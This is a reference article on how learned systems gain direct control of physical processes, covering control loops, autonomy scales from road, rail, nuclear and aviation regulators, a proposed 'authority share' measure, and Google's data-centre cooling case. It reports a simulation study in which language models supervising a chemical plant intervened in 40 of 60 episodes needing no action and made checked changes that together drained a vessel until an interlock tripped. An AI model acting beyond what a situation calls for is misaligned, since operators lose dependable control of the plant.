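# How quickly learned systems gain direct control of physical critical systems

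## What it means for a learned system to control a physical process

Control systems run power stations, chemical plants, water works, railways and traffic signals. They measure what the equipment is doing, compare it with what the operators want, and reduce the difference by adjusting actuators such as valves, pumps, breakers and signal heads. Traditionally, engineers write the rules for those adjustments. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Such systems have long forecast demand, flagged failing machines and suggested better settings to control-room operators, and in some places they now make the adjustments themselves. For instance, the Japanese company ENEOS announced in March 2023 that an AI-enabled system would operate a distillation column at its Yokkaichi site, and Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*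 reports that it still does.

It is hard to say how quickly learned systems are gaining direct control of critical physical systems, partly because "AI control" covers very different arrangements. A model that predicts tomorrow's water demand and a model that opens a sluice gate may use the same mathematics, but they differ in their place in the control system and in whether a person stands between the model's output and the equipment.

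### One loop: the level in a tank

A control loop can keep the water in a tank three metres deep while customers draw from it. NIST, the US standards institute, lists three parts for any control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes). In the tank, a sensor measures the water level. A controller compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, here the inlet valve, carries out the command, the level changes, and the sensor detects the change.

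Suppose customers begin to draw an extra 5 cubic metres an hour. If the tank's floor covers 10 square metres, the level falls half a metre every hour until something responds. The simplest rule opens the valve in proportion to the error, say by 10 cubic metres an hour for each metre the level is too low. This stops the fall but leaves the tank half a metre short for good, since it takes a half-metre error to keep the extra water coming. Engineers therefore add a term that keeps growing while any error remains, and often another that responds to how fast the error is changing:

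command = K₁ × error + K₂ × (accumulated error) + K₃ × (rate of change of error)

Most controllers in the chemical industry are proportional-integral-differential (PID) controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). An engineer tunes the controller's three constants. An ordinary PID loop acts all day without human approval, but it involves no learning.

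Control loops can also be nested. The level controller may send a setpoint to a flow controller, which moves the valve. Anything that can change a setpoint can therefore move the valve indirectly, often within seconds.

### The layers above the valve

The usual way to describe these arrangements is the Purdue model, a reference scheme from the 1990s that sorts equipment into levels. The tank's sensor and valve are at level 0. The local controller, typically a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller, is at level 1. Level 2 contains the operators' screens and the supervisory systems that send setpoints down and collect readings. Level 3 contains site-wide systems, such as the archive of past measurements, and levels 4 and 5 contain the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity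 agency CISA and allied agencies, places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

The levels on this map show where a system runs, which is a poor guide to how much authority it has. A small model inside a level 1 controller may only detect odd readings, while an optimiser on a distant server may write setpoints for a whole plant.

Control engineers also sort the layers by what they decide and how often. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers. At the top, an optimiser works out the most profitable steady operating point from prices and plant limits every few hours or days. A supervisory controller then steers the plant towards that point. At the bottom, a regulatory layer of PID loops and similar controllers carries out the supervisory controller's decisions within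 seconds.

The supervisory layer commonly uses model predictive control. At each step the controller takes the current state of the plant and uses a model to predict what would follow from various sequences of moves. It then solves an optimisation problem:

choose the next N moves to minimise the sum of (predicted distance from the setpoint + cost of control effort), subject to the plant model and the plant's limits

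A model predictive controller plans a sequence of moves, applies only the first, then measures and solves the problem again. On the tank, it could start filling before the morning peak if its model included the peak, whereas the PID loop responds only after an error appears.

An interlock is a fixed, separate safety function that blocks or stops an action regardless of the main controller's commands. The most complete version is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that engineers historically kept these systems physically separate from the rest of the controls, though some modern designs let the two communicate.

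The separation is only useful if the interlock works. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England was filling with petrol. The official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, describes two forms of level control on the tank, a gauge for staff to watch and an independent high-level switch meant to shut down filling automatically. Both failed, and the tank overflowed, leading to an explosion the next morning.

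### Where a learned model can sit

A learned model can enter this structure at several points. The table follows the tank through them.

| Position of the model | What it puts out | What comes between output and valve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | Expected demand for the next day | An operator decides whether to do anything, and what |
| Recommendation | "Raise the setpoint to 3.4 metres" | An operator judges the advice and enters the value |
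| Recommendation with one-click approval | The same change, ready to send | An operator presses a button |
| Setpoint writing | A new setpoint, sent to the level controller | Any automatic checks, then the level controller |
| Direct actuator command | A valve position | Any automatic checks |
| Safety function | A decision to shut the inlet, or to leave it open | Nothing, unless a second interlock exists |

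In the recommendation rows, the model works in advisory mode, proposing actions for a person to take. Setpoint writing and direct commands are closed-loop mode, in which the model's output reaches the controller or actuator without prior human approval. Actuation authority begins with closed-loop mode. It is the standing permission and technical ability to change an actuator or setpoint without a person approving each change first.

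"Open loop" and "closed loop" mean different things in different fields. Power-plant papers often call advisory mode "open loop". In general control engineering, "closed loop" means only that measurements feed back into the commands, so an ordinary PID loop is also closed-loop. NIST uses "open loop" for equipment that runs on established settings. A paper that reports closed-loop control by a neural network may use the term in either sense, and sometimes the loop is inside a simulator.

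One-click approval is classed as an advisory mode, but it deserves more suspicion than that suggests. The operator still formally makes the decision, but approving a proposal takes less effort than checking it. If operators accept nearly every proposal within a second or two, the system is close to closed-loop mode in practice, and this would be detectable only from a log of acceptance rates and response times.

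Letting a model write setpoints removes the person but keeps the lower controllers. A simulation study gives some reason to think this is more than a mild form of authority, even though the model never touches a valve. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of upsets in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The models ran when an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. They could move nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four audited procedures or order a shutdown. They could not write to the plant's eleven valves or its agitator. Software checked each proposal against fixed bounds and, for setpoint and loop changes, simulated the following six hours.

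Of the 156 episodes that the models supervised, three ended when an interlock stopped the plant, each time because of the level in the same vessel. In one of the three, the basic control loops would have handled the disturbance on their own. The model made five changes in under six hours. Each passed the checks, but together they caused a slow oscillation that drained the vessel about seven hours after the last change. Neither keeping the model from controlling the valves directly nor checking its changes one at a time prevented this, so the interlock was the only safeguard left.

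The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that called for no action. Conventional advanced control, tuned for this plant, kept it running through all 39 of its own episodes and made more product. But the models rescued nearly every episode in which the stripped-down basic loops failed. Alhazmi gave both the models and the checking software an exact simulator that knew the disturbances in advance, which no real plant has. Because they shared the simulator, an error in it would have caused errors in both.

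When a model sends commands directly to actuators, there is no lower controller beneath it, so the model must respond as fast as the physical process requires. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) tested this on a physical greenhouse testbed, where a language model received goals in plain language, consulted past data or a prediction tool, and issued actuator commands with brief written reasons. A greenhouse warms and cools slowly, which gives the model time to respond, but a language model that needs several seconds to answer could not control a loop that has to act in milliseconds.

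In every other case in the table, a fixed interlock can still catch the model's mistakes. With a learned safety function, the model itself would do the interlock's job, and it could fail by doing nothing. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

### Learned systems and older automation

Machines that act alone are much older than machine learning. The float valve in a toilet cistern controls the water level without supervision. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current exceeds a limit, faster than any person could. NIST notes that such devices can act without instructions from the control centre. Rail control systems can stop a train short of a flooded or occupied section. Many driverless metro trains run on fixed logic, and rule-based adaptive traffic signals lengthen a green light using a formula an engineer wrote.

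All of these have actuation authority, but none is learned, because their behaviour was designed rather than trained. An engineer can tell from a relay's settings what it will do at any current. No such settings specify how a neural network will respond to conditions outside its training data, and retraining can change how it responds to familiar ones. A count of "autonomous" or "automated" plants is therefore poor evidence of how common learned control is. The label "AI" doesn't show that a system is learned either, since CISA's guidance defines the term broadly enough to include ladder logic, the rule diagrams that technicians program into ordinary controllers, although its advice concentrates on machine learning.

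Some systems fall across the line. The most important is predictive control whose model comes from plant data. Himmel and colleagues write the plant's behaviour as a sum of two functions:

rate of change of the plant's state = f (from physics) + F (from data)

When F is zero, the model is pure engineering, though someone usually still has to fit a few constants to measurements. The model is entirely data-driven when f is zero, and mixtures of the two are called hybrid or grey-box models. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes such models for a supervisory controller on a small energy plant, where a rule-based controller can run the plant alone if the optimiser fails.

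Strictly by the definition, a predictive controller with a data-fitted model is at least partly a learned system. But engineers still write its objective, limits and search procedure, and a linear model with a few fitted constants is very different from a deep neural network. Learned control can look either established or recent depending on whether these controllers are counted, so it is sensible to report them separately.

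In other cases the learning happens before the plant starts. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* uses trial-and-error learning to tune a fixed operating recipe. Engineers can read the finished recipe and approve it once, after which it runs as ordinary automation. Himmel and colleagues describe a third case, in which they fit a function to imitate a conventional controller that is too slow to compute on small hardware. Engineers wrote the original rules, but the plant now runs an approximation of them. This approximation counts as a learned system because it may depart from the original where the training data were thin.

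### The question in measurable form

The speed at which learned systems gain control of a given kind of plant is the year-to-year change in three quantities. The first is the share of actuators and setpoints over which they hold actuation authority. The second is the width of their operating envelope, the range of values within which they may act. The third is their time in service, the share of operating hours during which they are switched on and in closed-loop mode. The industry tends to frame the matter more broadly, much as the trade fair ACHEMA does, in terms of which decisions people make now and which ones automation can take over.

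The share of a plant that a learned system is permitted to control can differ widely from the share it actually controls. If a plant has 100 control loops and a learned supervisor may write setpoints for 10 of them, its share by permission is 10 per cent. If the staff leave it in closed-loop mode for 60 per cent of the hours, its share by use is 6 per cent. Alhazmi found a similar gap in a small pilot on four scenarios, where a cautious rule about when the model could act lowered, from 100 per cent to about 41 per cent, the share of time it ran the plant without handing over to an operator.

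Direct control matters because a learned system's error can affect the plant before the operators notice it. Sites that run copies of the same model can make the same mistake at once, and a failure spreads more easily when their actions are more tightly coupled. Operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill they will need when the model fails. A connection that lets a model write to the control network also gives attackers a way in, especially if it can be reached from the internet.

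## Scales of autonomy and how to measure actuation authority

Several industries sort automated systems into numbered levels, from fully manual work to machines that run with nobody present. Engineers and regulators devised these scales for purposes such as dividing work between people and computers or deciding how much evidence an applicant must supply, not for measuring actuation authority. The line between advice and action falls at different points on different scales, and none of them records how many hours a system is in use, so recording levels year by year is not enough to follow the spread of learned control.

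### Ten steps and four stages

Much of this work goes back to a list Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Isaksson, 2019) gives all ten steps. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At steps 2 to 4 it offers every option, then a few, then a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. From step 7 onwards the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at step 7, only if asked at step 8, and only if it decides to at step 9. At step 10 it acts and ignores the person.

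Actuation authority begins at step 6, where a change goes ahead even if the operator is busy with another alarm. At step 5, nothing would happen in that case. Steps 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the operator hears afterwards, which affects whether anyone can correct a mistake but not what the machine may move.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a low or a high degree. A model that forecasts water demand automates much of the analysis and none of the action. A float valve does almost no analysis, but its action is fully automatic. One-click approval leaves the choice with the operator but automates the execution, so it counts as advice at the third stage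 and as automation at the fourth, which is why later scales disagree about how to classify it.

### Scales built around a driver

The best-known scale is J3016, which the engineering society SAE publishes for road vehicles. Its latest edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Level 0 means no driving automation. At Level 1 the system supports steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both. The driver supervises continually at both levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the car drives itself under defined conditions without needing a person to take over, and at Level 5 it does so under all conditions in which humans can drive.

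At Level 1 of the SAE scale, the first level above zero, a car already controls its own throttle or steering. The scale excludes systems that only inform or warn, even if drivers always follow their advice. It also excludes emergency braking and stability control, because they intervene only for a moment and do not drive on a sustained basis. A similar scale for chemical plants would omit a learned safety function that can shut down the whole unit.

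The level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. It also reflects the role the designers gave the driver, whatever the driver does, so someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The main change from Level 2 to Level 4 is that the driver no longer supervises the car, which gains little extra command over its own machinery.

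IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the international standard for urban railways, defines grades of automation from non-automated operation (GoA1) to unattended operation (GoA4). At GoA1 a driver moves the train. At GoA2 the train drives itself between stations while the driver stays in the cab. GoA3 trains are driverless, but an attendant operates the doors and drives in an emergency, according to Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*. Automated control of the train's movement begins at GoA2, and the higher grades mainly describe which staff remain on board.

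The IEC lists mandatory and optional functions for each grade of automation, and no grade requires machine learning. The number of GoA4 lines is a rough measure even of ordinary automation, because the equipment may cover only part of a line.

### Scales that regulators wrote for AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, draws the clearest line between AI that advises and AI that acts. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, contains five "notional" levels, and the line falls between Levels 2 and 3. Level 0 means no AI. At Level 1, AI gives guidance or optimises something that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, its recommendations could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, the algorithm decides and operates under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without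 relying on human oversight.

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 changes the possible consequences much more than the person's role, so the same software could be at Level 1 in a warehouse and at Level 2 in a control room. In a footnote, NRC also distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, as when a reactor protection system trips at a fixed limit, from autonomy, in which the system learns from data when to act and what to do. This is close to the distinction between ordinary and learned control. The table dates from 2023, and NRC published a newer AI plan in September 2025.

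The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a finer scale. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA treats a human and a machine as a team, in which either one has authority if it can decide something without the other's consent. It then divides systems into six levels:

- **1A:** the system helps a person gather or analyse information.
- **1B:** it helps the person decide, for example by suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends.
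- **2A:** it acts automatically, and the person can check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **2B:** it takes some decisions in relative independence, and the person can still intervene in every action.
- **3A:** it decides and acts, and the person can override it only when safety or security requires, after an alert.
- **3B:** nobody is involved.

Systems begin to act at level 2A, yet the same scheme gives the human "full" authority there and reduces it to "partial" only at 2B. In the example, an aircraft decides to go ahead with an automatic landing and lands unless the pilot abandons it. Such a system has actuation authority, however much authority the pilot keeps, because nobody approves its decisions beforehand. Level 2A also includes a different case, in which the pilot decides and the system only carries out the steps, such as configuring the aircraft for its approach.

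EASA assigns each system one permanent level, the highest it can reach, and tells applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt. For cars, by contrast, the level changes with the feature in use. EASA's rule suits a regulator, who has to assess the most a system could do. It is much less useful for measuring change, because an aircraft whose crew never switch the system on has the same level as one whose crew use it on every flight.

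The scale is also changing. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists a new Level 0 for information processing that is not linked to any decision. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA released for comment the same year, covers Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, in which people typically write the rules. The 2024 levels apply only to machine learning, so anyone comparing counts across the two issues will first have to separate out the learned systems.

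### The process-industry scale

Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020), in *The autonomous industrial plant*, adapted the idea of driving levels to process plants. They worked at ABB, a large supplier of control systems. Isaksson, one of the co-authors, had presented the levels a year earlier in these terms:

- **Level 0:** people do everything without assistance.
- **Level 1:** the automation system provides decision support.
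- **Level 2:** it takes control in certain situations when people ask, for instance to start up the plant.
- **Level 3:** it is in control in certain situations, raises issues and proposes solutions, and people confirm.
- **Level 4:** it has full control in certain situations while people supervise.
- **Level 5:** it runs everything, and people may be absent.

The levels do not clearly separate advice from action. The system takes control at Level 2, but human confirmation reappears at Level 3. A separate description of the control room, which Isaksson marks as work in progress, puts automatic control loops at Level 1, so an ordinary plant full of PID loops is at Level 1 before anyone installs a learned model. The problem seems to be that the levels combine who takes the action with how many situations the automation can handle.

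Plants are also less uniform than cars. Isaksson notes that a driver manages speed and lane position, while a control room manages dozens to hundreds of setpoints, and that operators cannot easily move from one plant to another. He therefore describes the levels separately for the control room, for field work and maintenance, and for planning. A plant might be at Level 3 in one of these areas and Level 1 in another.

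A plant can also move up this scale without any learning. In *Autonomous systems*, a review written five years after ABB first proposed its levels, Isaksson and Gamer describe a "one button start-up" for the Aasta Hansteen gas field off Norway that saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours. An automatic start-up on request fits Level 2 well. They say the key was to automate knowledge that ABB and its customer had built up over years of running platforms, which sounds more like engineers writing sequences than a model learning from data.

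### One controller on six scales

Suppose a neural network calculates a new target level for the water tank every five minutes. The utility could connect it in three ways. An operator could read each new target and type it in. The operator could instead approve the target with one click, and the software would send it. Or the network could write the setpoint directly, anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, while an operator watches and can switch the network off. The table places each arrangement on the six scales. The road and rail entries are analogies, since neither standard covers water tanks.

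| Scale | Operator types in the advice | Operator approves with one click | Model writes the setpoint, operator watching | Restricted to learned systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 1978 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 7 | No |
| Road vehicles, SAE | No level | No level | Level 1 | No |
| Urban rail, IEC | GoA1 | GoA1 or GoA2 | GoA2 | No |
| Nuclear, NRC | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | AI only |
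| Aviation, EASA | Level 1B | Level 2A | Level 2A or 2B | Yes, in the 2024 issue |
| Process plants, Isaksson | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 2 or 4 | No |

The main disagreement is over one-click approval, where a person approves an action and the software sends the command. The aviation scale points to 2A, because Level 1B requires the user alone to carry out the action. A nuclear regulator might reasonably count the button press as both vetting and carrying out the action, which would leave the system at Level 2. The rail grade depends on whether the click is more like driving or giving permission, since on many GoA2 railways a driver presses a button to depart and the train does the rest. A survey that treated every 2A system as closed-loop would therefore include systems that cannot move anything until a person agrees.

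On the process-industry scale, a plant could give its software more authority and go down a level. With one-click approval, the tank is nearest to Level 3, because the system proposes actions and people confirm them. Without the approval step, it is at Level 2 if operators switch the model on for particular tasks, or Level 4 if the model runs routinely.

Levels can also change while the machinery stays the same. If the utility moved the operator to a distant office to oversee twenty tanks and respond only to alarms, the aviation level would probably rise to 3A, though the model's control over the valve would not change. Supervision matters a great deal for safety, but a higher level would not mean that learned systems had gained control of more equipment.

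Most of the scales still give a rough threshold for counting a system as closed-loop. The threshold is step 6 on the 1978 list, Level 1 for cars, GoA2 for trains and Level 3 for nuclear plants. In aviation it is Level 2A, excluding cases in which a person makes the decision. An ABB level is not enough to classify a system without a description of the system. For cars, trains and process plants, someone must also check whether the system is learned.

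### What a single level hides

Two systems can have the same autonomy level even if one has a much wider operating envelope. Suppose one model may move the tank's target depth by 10 centimetres and another by 4 metres. If the tank's floor area is 10 square metres, the first model can add or remove 1 cubic metre of water and the second 40. Both would be at Level 3 on the nuclear scale.

The levels also omit speed, although the value of human oversight depends on it. An override helps only if a person can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the damage occurs:

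time available = safety margin ÷ speed at which the process uses it up

If a wrong command lets in 20 cubic metres an hour more than customers draw, the water level in the tank rises 2 metres an hour. With half a metre to spare, the tank overflows in 15 minutes. That is enough time for an operator at the screen but far too little for one who must drive to the site. A circuit breaker can open in well under a second, so a person can only deal with the consequences. EASA comes closest to recording how long a person has to intervene when it distinguishes a user who can intervene in every action from one who can override only after an alert, but it gives no times.

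An operator who has time to intervene may not see a reason to. During the slow oscillation in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, an operator would have had hours to use an override but little reason to, because every change had passed the checks.

Some actions are also much easier to undo than others. An operator can quickly restore an old setpoint but cannot recover water that has gone down a drain. A command can be easier to reverse than its effect, as when a breaker takes seconds to reclose but the chemical plant that lost power may take days to restart. Two systems at the same level may therefore expose their owners to very different losses.

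A single level for a whole site also hides differences within it. ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm with its own autonomy scale, notes that units and lines in one plant are likely to be at different levels. Analysts sometimes average levels anyway. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports survey results on another industry scale that put North American companies at an average of 3.31, with a target of 4.16 by 2030, and companies in Asia and the Gulf states at 3.78. Levels are ranks, so the distance from 2 to 3 may not equal the distance from 3 to 4. One plant at Level 1 and one at Level 5 have the same average as two plants at Level 3, but only the first pair includes a plant that runs itself. A rise in the average from 3.31 to 4.16 would probably mean that something had changed, but it would not show how much equipment had passed to automatic control, let alone to learned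 systems.

### The dispute over levels

Sheridan himself questioned how people used his list of levels, saying in 2000 that readers had taken it more seriously than he expected. Critics have since objected that a single scale assumes more control for the machine always means less for the person. A counter-example is a controller that holds a tank steady while giving its operator better displays and a quicker override. It increases both the automation and the operator's command of the process, and no level on the scale describes that combination.

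A longer-running argument is about whether levels predict how people behave. Researchers hoped that a designer could choose a level and know roughly how it would affect an operator's workload, awareness and ability to recover from a failure. The human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned both the evidence for such predictions and their use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed. They wrote that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

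The four-stage model's central idea is that more automation makes routine work easier and more accurate but leaves people less prepared when the automation fails. Wickens (2017), a co-author of the model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. That is a fairly modest claim, and the two sides may be closer than the exchange suggests, since one can accept the trade-off as a tendency and still doubt that it predicts what will happen in a particular control room.

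Measuring actuation authority depends little on who is right about operators' behaviour, because permissions and wiring determine whether a model can write to a valve. The dispute matters more when people draw conclusions from a system's level of autonomy. A label such as "supervised by a human" means that someone has the job of supervising, but if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, it is weak evidence that this person would catch a given mistake.

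The practical defence of levels is stronger. SAE's ten-year review of the road-vehicle scale (2024) describes it as a "learning device" that first gave engineers common terms and later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation. ABB's levels also spread. According to Isaksson and Gamer, a German industry platform published them, and ABB strongly influenced a set of levels for ships that uses terms such as "eyes-on" and "hands-off". A common vocabulary is useful even when it measures badly, and most problems begin when people treat the labels as quantities.

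Another response is to keep the levels but use several at once. National Highways' *Autonomy Capability Levels*, a scheme for construction machinery from the body that runs England's main roads, scores five factors separately: observe, understand, decide, act and responsibility. This resembles the four stages of 2000. An excavator that sees and plans well but cannot dig without permission would score high on the first factors and low on acting. Such a profile would remove much of the confusion over one-click approval, although it still omits the envelope and the hours.

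### Authority share

A better measure for following change over time would start from the equipment and ask how much of it a learned system controls, and for how long. The formula below is this reference's own illustration and is not an industry standard:

authority share = sum of (capacity × closed-loop flag × time in service) ÷ total capacity

The sum covers every unit in the chosen population, including those without a learned system. The flag is 1 if a learned system has actuation authority over the unit, and 0 otherwise. A system with a veto window scores 1, and one with one-click approval scores 0. Time in service is a fraction between 0 and 1.

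In a hypothetical fleet of ten 100-megawatt power-station units, four have the software. Only three of those four can run in closed loop, and they do so 60 per cent of the time.

| Units | Capacity | Closed-loop flag | Time in service | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with closed-loop software | 300 MW | 1 | 0.6 | 180 MW |
| 1 with advisory software | 100 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 MW |
| 6 without the software | 600 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 MW |
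| Total | 1,000 MW | | | 180 MW |

The authority share is 180 ÷ 1,000, or 18 per cent. Counting installations gives 40 per cent, and counting units that can run in closed loop gives 30 per cent.

The gap matters even more when measuring the rate of change. Suppose that a year later the same three units run in closed loop 90 per cent of the time. The authority share rises from 18 to 27 per cent, while the installation count stays at 40 per cent. Suppose instead that the fourth unit also switches to closed loop, but operators grow wary and use the software only 45 per cent of the time on all four. The number of closed-loop units rises by a third, but the authority share stays at 18 per cent.

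Each term needs its own data. Capacity data is the easiest to find, since public registers often list the megawatts of power stations. Capacity would be measured in cubic metres a day for water works, and perhaps by the number of vehicles passing through each junction for traffic signals. These units can't be added together across sectors, so each sector needs its own share.

Setting the closed-loop flag requires commissioning records or the control system's configuration, which show whether the model's output can reach the controller and whether anyone must approve it. A supplier's statement that AI "controls" a plant is not enough. The same records should show whether the system is learned or is older software relabeled as "AI".

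Time in service is the hardest to obtain because it requires logs of the controller's mode and of the plant's operating hours, and often only the operator has both. Without them, an outsider can still set limits on the share. With only a list of the four installations, the outsider could place it anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent. Knowing which units can run in closed loop would lower the upper limit to 30 per cent, and with the logs the share could be calculated as 18 per cent.

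The choice of denominator can also make the share misleading. If a supplier calculated the share across only its own four customers, the result would be 180 ÷ 400, or 45 per cent. The inputs would all be correct, but the figure would exclude the six units whose owners never bought the software.

Even with perfect data, the formula is coarse. It counts a unit's full 100 megawatts whether the model controls the fuel supply or one cooling fan. If the software on the three units could write to only 10 of every 100 setpoints, its share of setpoints would be 1.8 per cent, and that figure still weights all setpoints equally. The formula also weights each unit by capacity rather than output, so a station that runs for a few weeks each winter counts as much as one of the same size that runs all year. Using annual generation instead of capacity would correct this, provided the logs cover the same year.

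The width of the operating envelope has no obvious place in the product, because half of a valve's permitted range may carry far less than half the risk. It is better to report the width separately, along with the time available for an override.

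## Case reports from chemical plants and data centres

Companies sometimes publish case reports about a learned system taking over equipment that people used to run. These reports are good evidence for the closed-loop flag in the authority share, because they usually make clear whether a person approves each change. They are much weaker evidence for time in service, and companies seldom report failed attempts. Two of the fullest public records concern the cooling of Google's data centres and a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan.

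### Google's cooling plant

A data centre's servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer who helped design and run Google's data centres, began applying machine learning to their operating data in about 2013. In *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he recalls watching AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind lab, play Go in 2016. He then emailed DeepMind to suggest that cooling was the same kind of game, with a score to improve, controls to adjust and limits to respect.

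In July 2016, Google (2016) announced that the resulting system had reduced the energy its cooling used by up to 40 per cent. DeepMind explained the method. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy the whole building uses ÷ energy the computers use

Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommendations likely to breach an operating limit. The controls were the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers and the setpoints for injecting chilled water, according to *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 paper by Lazic, Lu and colleagues from another team at Google.

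At this stage the system only gave advice. Gao says the pilot covered a couple of data centres, where staff reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. At a site in Iowa, he and the operators concluded from the proposals that the system had learned the wrong thing, but they tried the settings anyway and energy use dropped.

DeepMind supported the 40 per cent figure with a graph of one "typical day" of testing and promised a fuller publication. A single day is weak evidence because cooling demand varies with the weather and the computing load. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim was later criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

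The advice worked well, but Gao says the operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes and typing in the new settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned some good practices from the system but found that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. This is the developers' account, but it is plausible, and it suggests that advisory systems can themselves create pressure for closed-loop control, because the more often good advice changes, the more work people must do to carry it out.

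Gao describes standing in a 90-megawatt data centre while a colleague, Veda Panneershelvam, submitted a code change from a laptop, and a chiller the size of a bus started up beside them. At the time, nobody on the team knew whether software in the cloud could safely run machinery of that size.

Google's graph of results under direct control starts in September 2017, and the company announced the change in August 2018. The system repeats the same cycle every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

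1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of actions.
3. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety limits.
4. The local control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits and carries them out.

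Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail on the third step. They describe a later DeepMind controller for commercial buildings, whose algorithm they call similar to the one in Google's data centres. At each step it samples 100,000 permitted actions and discards those likely to break a limit. It then usually takes the action with the lowest score:

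score = predicted energy use + α × disagreement among the networks

Networks trained on the same data tend to give similar outputs in familiar conditions and different outputs in unfamiliar ones. The second term therefore steers the controller away from actions that the data barely cover, and a larger α strengthens this effect.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two apply before a command reaches the equipment. The system drops actions in which it has low confidence, and checks in the cloud and on site both compare the rest with fixed limits. Two more run continuously, with software watching for breaches of the safety limits and the cloud staying in contact with the site. The other four govern how control passes from the AI. After a breach, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer avoids jolting the equipment. Ordinary rule-based control is ready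 to take over, and operators can override the AI at any moment.

Most of these protections would still work if the neural networks were wrong. The main exception is the confidence estimate, because networks with the same flaw can agree on a bad action. Google also accepted smaller savings to keep the operating envelope narrow, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao give no figures for its width.

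The reported improvement over the historical baseline, measured in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. A plant that needed 0.50 kilowatts per ton before AI control would have needed 0.44 at launch and about 0.35 nine months later.

Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They may well be right, but the graph cannot separate the effect of learning from other changes. It shows a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been running for only months, and the later points include a winter. One of Google's operators singled out how the system used winter conditions to make colder water.

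The 40% figure from 2016 is a reduction in cooling energy during tests, and the 30% figure from 2018 is an average efficiency gain across several data centres. The two figures therefore do not show that direct control saved less than advice.

Lazic and colleagues documented a smaller Google experiment much more fully. Their controller set the fan speeds and water valves of dozens of air-handling units on one server floor, with a new decision every 30 seconds. It began with almost no knowledge of the building and learned by making small random moves on the live floor for three hours:

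next command = last command + random step, kept between a minimum and a maximum

The team took the safe range from past operation and capped the size of each step to protect the hardware. A predictive controller then used the resulting simple linear model to choose its moves. In tests of about a day each, the controller averaged 110 on the team's own measure of fan power and water use (lower is better) with a model trained on those three hours, and 118 with a model trained on a week of ordinary records. The ordinary records were less useful because the existing PID controllers had hardly varied anything, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a controller from a plant's archive.

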